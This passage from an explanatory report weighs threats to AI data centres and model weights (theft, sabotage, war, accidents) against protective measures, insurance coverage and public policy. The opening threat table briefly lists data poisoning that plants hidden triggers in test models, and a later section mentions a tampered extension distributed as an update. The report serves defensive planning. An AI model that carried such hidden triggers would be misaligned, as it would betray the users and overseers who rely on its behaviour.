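| Data poisoning | Unknown | Unknown | Hidden triggers in researchers' test models | Possible through retraining, which may take months | Good experiments, little evidence from real attacks |
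| Insider misconduct | A handful of public cases | Stolen files or wasted computing time | Possibly more than 1,000 files from Google; a claim of $1.1 million at ByteDance | Good after most sabotage, poor after theft | Weak, because companies can keep cases quiet |
| Physical sabotage and violence | Many threats, few attacks | Evacuations and local damage | Four days without power for parts of Berlin | Days for cables, a year or more for some transformers | Good on individual cases, weak on trends |
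| Military attack | 14 attacks in 2026 that owners or the press reported, all in countries already under fire | Loss of a building and some of its data | Three of Yandex's six data centres in four days | Weeks for main services; some data is gone for good | Strong on damage, weak on the risk in peacetime |
| Export controls and shortages | Repeated changes since 2022 | Higher prices and delayed expansion | $4.5 billion charge at Nvidia | Slow; replacing Taiwan's factories would take years | Good on past controls, weak on a Taiwan crisis |
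| Natural hazards | Regular worldwide, rare at any one site | Hours or days | Nearly three months' stoppage at a Renesas chip plant | Usually good if equipment survives | Good for infrastructure in general, limited for AI sites |
| Power faults, equipment faults and fires | The most common causes of serious data centre outages | Hours; often more than $100,000 | 858 terabytes lost and weeks of disruption in Daejeon | Usually good, except for data without a backup | Strong for ordinary sites, weak for new AI sites |
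| Faulty software and configuration changes | Common | Hours, sometimes across many countries | Nearly 24 hours of disruption at Microsoft | Usually complete | Strong |

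## Protective measures that help against one threat and hurt against another

Keeping a second copy of a model's weights in another country can protect an AI company from losing them to a fire or a drone strike, but it also gives thieves a second place to steal them from. Many protective measures involve a similar trade-off. The table shows how five of them affect the main threats.

| Measure | Thieves | Saboteurs | Insiders | War | Natural hazards and accidents |
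|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies at several sites | Hurts: more places to break into | Helps | Mixed: harder to destroy every copy, easier to steal one | Helps if the sites are far apart | Helps |
| Data stored abroad | Mixed: the host state may demand access | Helps | Little effect | Helps | Helps |
| Fast patching | Helps, unless the update is malicious | Helps against hackers only | Little effect | Helps against state hackers only | Hurts: more faulty updates |
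| Tight access limits | Helps | Helps | Helps | Hurts: slower repairs | Hurts: slower repairs |
| A few large sites | Helps: easier to guard | Mixed: better guards, bigger loss | Helps: fewer staff to vet | Hurts | Hurts |

### Copies and secrecy

Suppose thieves have a 1 per cent chance each year of copying the weights from any one site, and fire, flood or attack has a 2 per cent chance of destroying the copy there. There is also a 0.1 per cent chance that an intruder with an administrator's password wipes every copy at once. These figures are invented, and the calculation treats the sites as independent except in the wiping attack.

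| Sites holding the weights | Yearly chance of theft | Yearly chance of losing every copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 2.1% |
| 2 | 2.0% | 0.14% |
| 3 | 3.0% | 0.10% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 0.10% |

A second copy of the weights makes losing every copy about 15 times less likely. The next eight copies hardly reduce that risk further, but they make theft nearly five times as likely. If a theft cost the company $800 million and losing every copy cost $3 billion, moving from two sites to ten would raise the expected cost of theft by about $60 million a year and lower the expected cost of losing every copy by about $1 million a year.

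The real increase in theft could be smaller, because a thief with the right password might reach ten sites as easily as two. It could also be larger if the company spread the same security budget over more sites. Either way, an encrypted copy on disks with no network connection would protect the weights better than an eleventh online copy, because an intruder could not wipe it remotely. The company would have to store the key separately and avoid losing it.

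Companies spread weights across many sites mainly to serve customers, because the chips that run a model need its weights nearby. Using ten sites instead of two also greatly reduces the spare capacity each site needs to cover the loss of another. A company can limit the risk by spreading only the models it sells and keeping its newest, unreleased model at one or two sites, which the isolated enclaves in the draft SL5 standard would allow.

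Dividing up research secrets, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend, makes a company more vulnerable to staff departures. If only three people understand a training method, a few resignations could leave the company without that knowledge.

### Storing data abroad

Ukraine had stored critical data on servers in allied European countries, which helped limit the damage from Russia's attacks in 2026. Russia requires companies to store data at home. Nick Reiners, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, told the Associated Press that this made Russia's infrastructure "relatively easier to take down". Klimarev, the internet freedom campaigner, expects Russian companies to move computing work to Europe and thinks the government may relax its internet controls as a result.

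Similar rules stopped some of Amazon's customers in the Gulf from restoring their services elsewhere after the Iranian strikes. According to Christian, these customers must either keep all their data in the country and risk losing it to a missile, or keep a foreign backup and risk heavy fines. Christian thinks governments may eventually have to allow foreign backups.

Governments also have good reasons for these rules, because a foreign state may be able to force a company to hand over data. Under the US CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities with a warrant can demand data that a company under US jurisdiction controls, even if the servers are in another country. China's National Intelligence Law requires organisations to assist the state's intelligence work. A company therefore has to consider who owns the data centre as well as where it is. For an AI company, the data at risk could include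 customers' conversations and model weights.

Encryption solves much of the problem for backups, because a foreign government that seizes the disks cannot read them if the company keeps the keys in its home country. A model in use is harder to protect, because ordinary chips can run it only with the weights decrypted. Estonia has tried a legal solution, keeping copies of important state records in Luxembourg under a 2017 agreement that gives the server room protections similar to an embassy's. A private company would find it hard to get such an agreement.

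American companies may also face a financial penalty for spreading their sites across countries. In November 2026 President Trump threatened "a tremendous tax" on those that build AI data centres abroad, according to WFTV's *Trump seeks to penalize US companies that build AI data centers abroad*. He had not yet told his staff about the idea, and it was unclear how the government would enforce it.

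### Patching quickly or carefully

When a software maker publishes a security fix, attackers can study it to find the flaw it repairs. Testing the fix before installing it gives attackers more time to use the flaw, but installing it untested risks an outage like the NSA's.

Suppose a company has an untested fix with a 5 per cent chance of causing a $20 million outage, and each day of testing halves that chance. Each day without the fix brings a 0.5 per cent chance of a break-in costing $50 million. Installing the fix at once costs $1 million on average. Testing it for one or two days reduces this to $750,000, and a third day raises it to $875,000. If AI tools helped attackers find unpatched systems faster and raised the daily chance of a break-in to 2 per cent, one day of testing would bring the average cost to $1.5 million. The company would do better to install the fix at once and accept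 the higher risk of an outage.

Engineers can sometimes avoid this choice by switching off the vulnerable feature while they test the fix. They can also install the fix on a few servers first and keep the old version ready, although going back to it restores the vulnerability.

Installing updates quickly is dangerous when the update itself is malicious. A company that waited a day before installing ordinary updates would have avoided the tampered Claude Code extension, which stayed in Cursor's marketplace for about 11 hours. It therefore makes sense to install urgent security fixes quickly and let other updates wait. Attackers can disguise a malicious update as an urgent fix, so the company still needs to check where each update came from.

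### Access limits in an emergency

In October 2021 a faulty maintenance command disconnected Facebook's data centres from the internet for about six hours. Engineers could not log in remotely, and Facebook said afterwards that strict security at the buildings had slowed the staff sent to make repairs. The company still thought the trade-off was worthwhile, because the security helped every day and such outages were rare.

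Two-person approval can cause similar delays. Suppose three managers can approve emergency changes, and each has a 60 per cent chance of answering a call at night within ten minutes. The chance of reaching at least one is 94 per cent, but the chance of reaching the two required is 65 per cent. If an earthquake or air strike cut each manager's chance of answering to 30 per cent, the chance of reaching two would fall to 22 per cent. Having six managers would raise it to 58 per cent, but double the number of people a criminal could bribe.

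Companies can reduce the conflict by giving emergency staff narrow powers. An engineer may need to restart servers or redirect traffic at night, but should not need to export the model's weights to do so. The stricter rule can still apply to exports without delaying most repairs.

### Large sites as targets

One large site is cheaper to protect than several small ones because many security costs barely depend on a site's size. It takes about five people to staff one guard post around the clock, allowing for shifts and holidays. Ten sites with two posts each would need about 100 guards, while a single large site with four posts would need about 20. Better cameras and a dedicated security team could also be justified at the large site.

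In theory a country can defend a few large sites more easily than many small ones, but one successful attack on a large site does more damage. Reiners called Yandex "an excellent target" because so many of its services depended on a few data centres. Air defences near the Yandex sites failed to stop the drones, for reasons that were not immediately clear. The pro-war blogger quoted by The Kyiv Independent thought drones would always get through eventually, "if not on the first attempt, then on the second or third".

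Size also increases exposure to weather, since a tornado is more likely to hit a building that covers more ground. The reinsurer Swiss Re estimates that about 40 per cent of American data centre capacity is in areas often exposed to such dangers, according to Hindustan Times' *Data centres are straining the insurance market*. Operators also like to put backup batteries close to the AI chips to steady the power supply, but this makes a battery fire more likely to destroy the most expensive equipment.

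Dividing the work among several buildings offers little protection if they are close together. Loudoun County in Virginia has more than 200 data centres, with at least 100 more on the way. In Dogwood's *Loudoun's data centers could be a target*, Suhas Subramanyam, who represents the area in Congress, says the overhead power lines around them are easy to sabotage. He wants new lines underground, but the power company Dominion Energy argued that burying one disputed line would cost too much and take too long.

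### What insurance covers

Insurance pays some of the costs that a company's defences don't prevent. Terms vary, but a property policy generally covers physical damage and the resulting loss of income, while a cyber policy covers harm to data and computer systems.

| Event | Property policy | Cyber policy |
|---|---|---|
| Fire or storm destroys servers | Repairs and lost income | Usually nothing |
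| Criminals wipe files | Usually nothing | Recovery costs and lost income |
| Faulty update stops the service | Usually nothing | Lost income, if the policy covers accidental failures |
| Thieves copy the weights | Nothing | Investigation and legal claims, but rarely the lost value of the model |
| Missile hits a data centre | Nothing without separate war cover | Usually nothing |

Many outages leave the equipment undamaged. Wood (2026), in *The data center risk that rarely triggers a damage-based policy*, points out that property policies seldom pay for these outages. Wood adds that three financial regulators have each given a different answer about who should pay, and the question remains unsettled.

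Cyber insurance policies may start paying only after the first 12 or 24 hours of an outage. With a 12-hour wait, a policy would pay nothing for an 11-hour failure like CyrusOne's and would cover only the last two and a half hours of one like Amazon's in October 2025. The hypothetical AI company that earns $110 million a day would have to bear the first $55 million of losses from any outage, and the policy would cover none of its ten three-hour faults a year.

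The largest data centres are also hard to insure in full. Hindustan Times reports that the biggest insurance packages cover up to $8.5 billion, for projects worth up to $25 billion. If a fire or tornado destroyed a $25 billion project, its owners could bear $16.5 billion of the loss. Insurers want the business, since Swiss Re expects yearly premiums linked to data centres to grow from $11 billion to $24 billion by 2030. But an owner who wants full cover may find it easier to insure several smaller sites.

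### War exclusions and state-backed hacks

Insurers can pay for a fire because most of their other customers do not have one that year. A war may damage many customers' property at once, so ordinary policies exclude it and owners must buy separate war cover. Demand for this cover may grow. The insurance broker Howden found that data centre capacity recorded within 10 to 15 kilometres of active conflict zones in 2025 was about 60 per cent of the amount recorded over the previous five years, according to Világgazdaság's *Ripityára lőhetik a háborús övezetben rejtegetett amerikai adatközpontokat* (2026).

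A war exclusion in an insurance policy is much harder to apply to a cyber-attack than to a missile strike. In June 2017, malicious software called NotPetya, which Western governments attributed to the Russian military, spread from Ukraine to companies around the world. The American drug maker Merck claimed about $1.4 billion under its property insurance. Several insurers refused to pay because the policies excluded "hostile or warlike action". In 2023, a New Jersey appeals court ruled for Merck because the exclusion required military action and Merck was a civilian company far from the war. The remaining insurers settled in January 2024.

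Insurers responded by writing clearer exclusions. Since March 2023, the insurance market Lloyd's of London has required its cyber policies to exclude state-backed attacks that seriously impair a state's security or ability to function. Insurers must also specify in these policies how they will decide whether a state was responsible.

Hackers might wipe an American AI company's servers, and the US government might blame a foreign intelligence agency three months later. The exclusion would probably not apply if only the company and its customers suffered, but it might if hospitals, banks and government offices that depended on the model also stopped working. The insurer would normally have to prove that the exclusion applied, but the company might wait years for a court to decide. If the government never named the attacker, both sides would have to argue from incomplete technical evidence.

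The more a country depends on an AI company, the stronger the insurer's argument for refusing to pay becomes. If a government officially recognizes AI as critical infrastructure, meaning systems that a country cannot easily do without, the company could therefore get more government help but less reliable insurance.

### Public protection and who should pay

The main American proposal for protecting data centres is Subramanyam's *Data Infrastructure Risk Reduction Act* (2026). It would give the Department of Homeland Security, acting through CISA, 180 days to identify which data centres the government should treat as critical infrastructure and send Congress a strategy for defending them. Officials would have to consider nearby homes and the security of power and water supplies, especially overhead lines and substations. The bill does not fund protection or require companies to install it.

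Subramanyam introduced the bill on 7 May 2026, and a House subcommittee received it the next day. The bill-tracking site FastDemocracy (2026) listed no further action as of late July. In September Subramanyam included it in a package of four bills, according to his office's *Rep. Subramanyam Introduces National Data Center Plan* (2026). If Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027, he will have to introduce it again. His party won large majorities in both houses in November, which could improve the bill's chances.

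The United States recognises 16 critical infrastructure sectors, and AI is not one of them. In August the non-profit Americans for Responsible Innovation called for AI models, data centres and chips to form a new sector under CISA. Johnson (2026) explains in *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* that the designation would give companies access to government threat intelligence and help with incidents, often free of charge. Matt Hayden, a former homeland security official, expects the most advanced models to gain such protection eventually, perhaps through an existing sector such as information technology. He also predicts that government departments will fight over who leads the work.

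A new sector may be broader than necessary. CISA is starting to focus on individual systems whose loss would do the most harm, according to GovCIO Media's *CISA is Evolving How it Defines Critical Infrastructure*. Designation could also bring reporting duties. Under rules that the government expected to complete in autumn 2026, covered organisations would have to report serious cyber incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours, according to Mondaq's *Scope Issues For Cos. To Consider Ahead Of Cyber Rules*. Companies dislike duplicate paperwork, but these reports would help fill gaps in what is known about attacks on AI companies.

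Britain has gone further towards regulation. It declared data centres critical national infrastructure in 2024, and its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would give their operators legal security duties. The bill generally covers sites of at least one megawatt, or ten megawatts if they serve only their owner, according to Foot Anstey's *Cyber Security & Resilience Bill*. In *Regulating data centres* (2026), Gowling WLG expected the bill to become law later that year, while the law firm Baker McKenzie expected it to take full effect only by 2028. Regulators could recover their costs from the companies they oversee, according to techUK's *What are the key areas of focus*.

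There are good arguments for some public spending. A company cannot lawfully run its own air defences or retaliate against a foreign state. It also has too little reason to prevent harm that falls mainly on others, such as patients whose hospital loses its computer systems. People living near data centres may also be in danger. Rep. Subramanyam says some of his constituents live within 100 feet of one (press release from his office, *Rep. Subramanyam Introduces Bill to Protect Homes and Property Near Data Centers*, 2026).

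But data centre owners include some of the richest companies in the world, and many voters resent them. About three-quarters of voters in the November elections opposed a new data centre in their community, WFTV reports. The White House has also dropped data centres from a list of critical technologies that guides research funding, under a strategy meant to keep agencies from competing with private investment, according to CNews. That list is separate from critical infrastructure status, but the same reasoning could apply to security spending. Another bill in Subramanyam's own package would push states to charge data centres for the power equipment they need, according to MeriTalk's *Subramanyam Calls for Community-first Approach to Data Centers*.

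Public protection could also encourage companies to take more risks. If taxpayers paid to defend a data centre, its owner would have less reason to avoid a dangerous location or an oversized site. It seems fairer for governments to pay for air defence and intelligence, which only they can provide, and for companies to pay for guards, buried cables and spare transformers. A company that had to pay extra to protect one enormous site might build several smaller ones instead.
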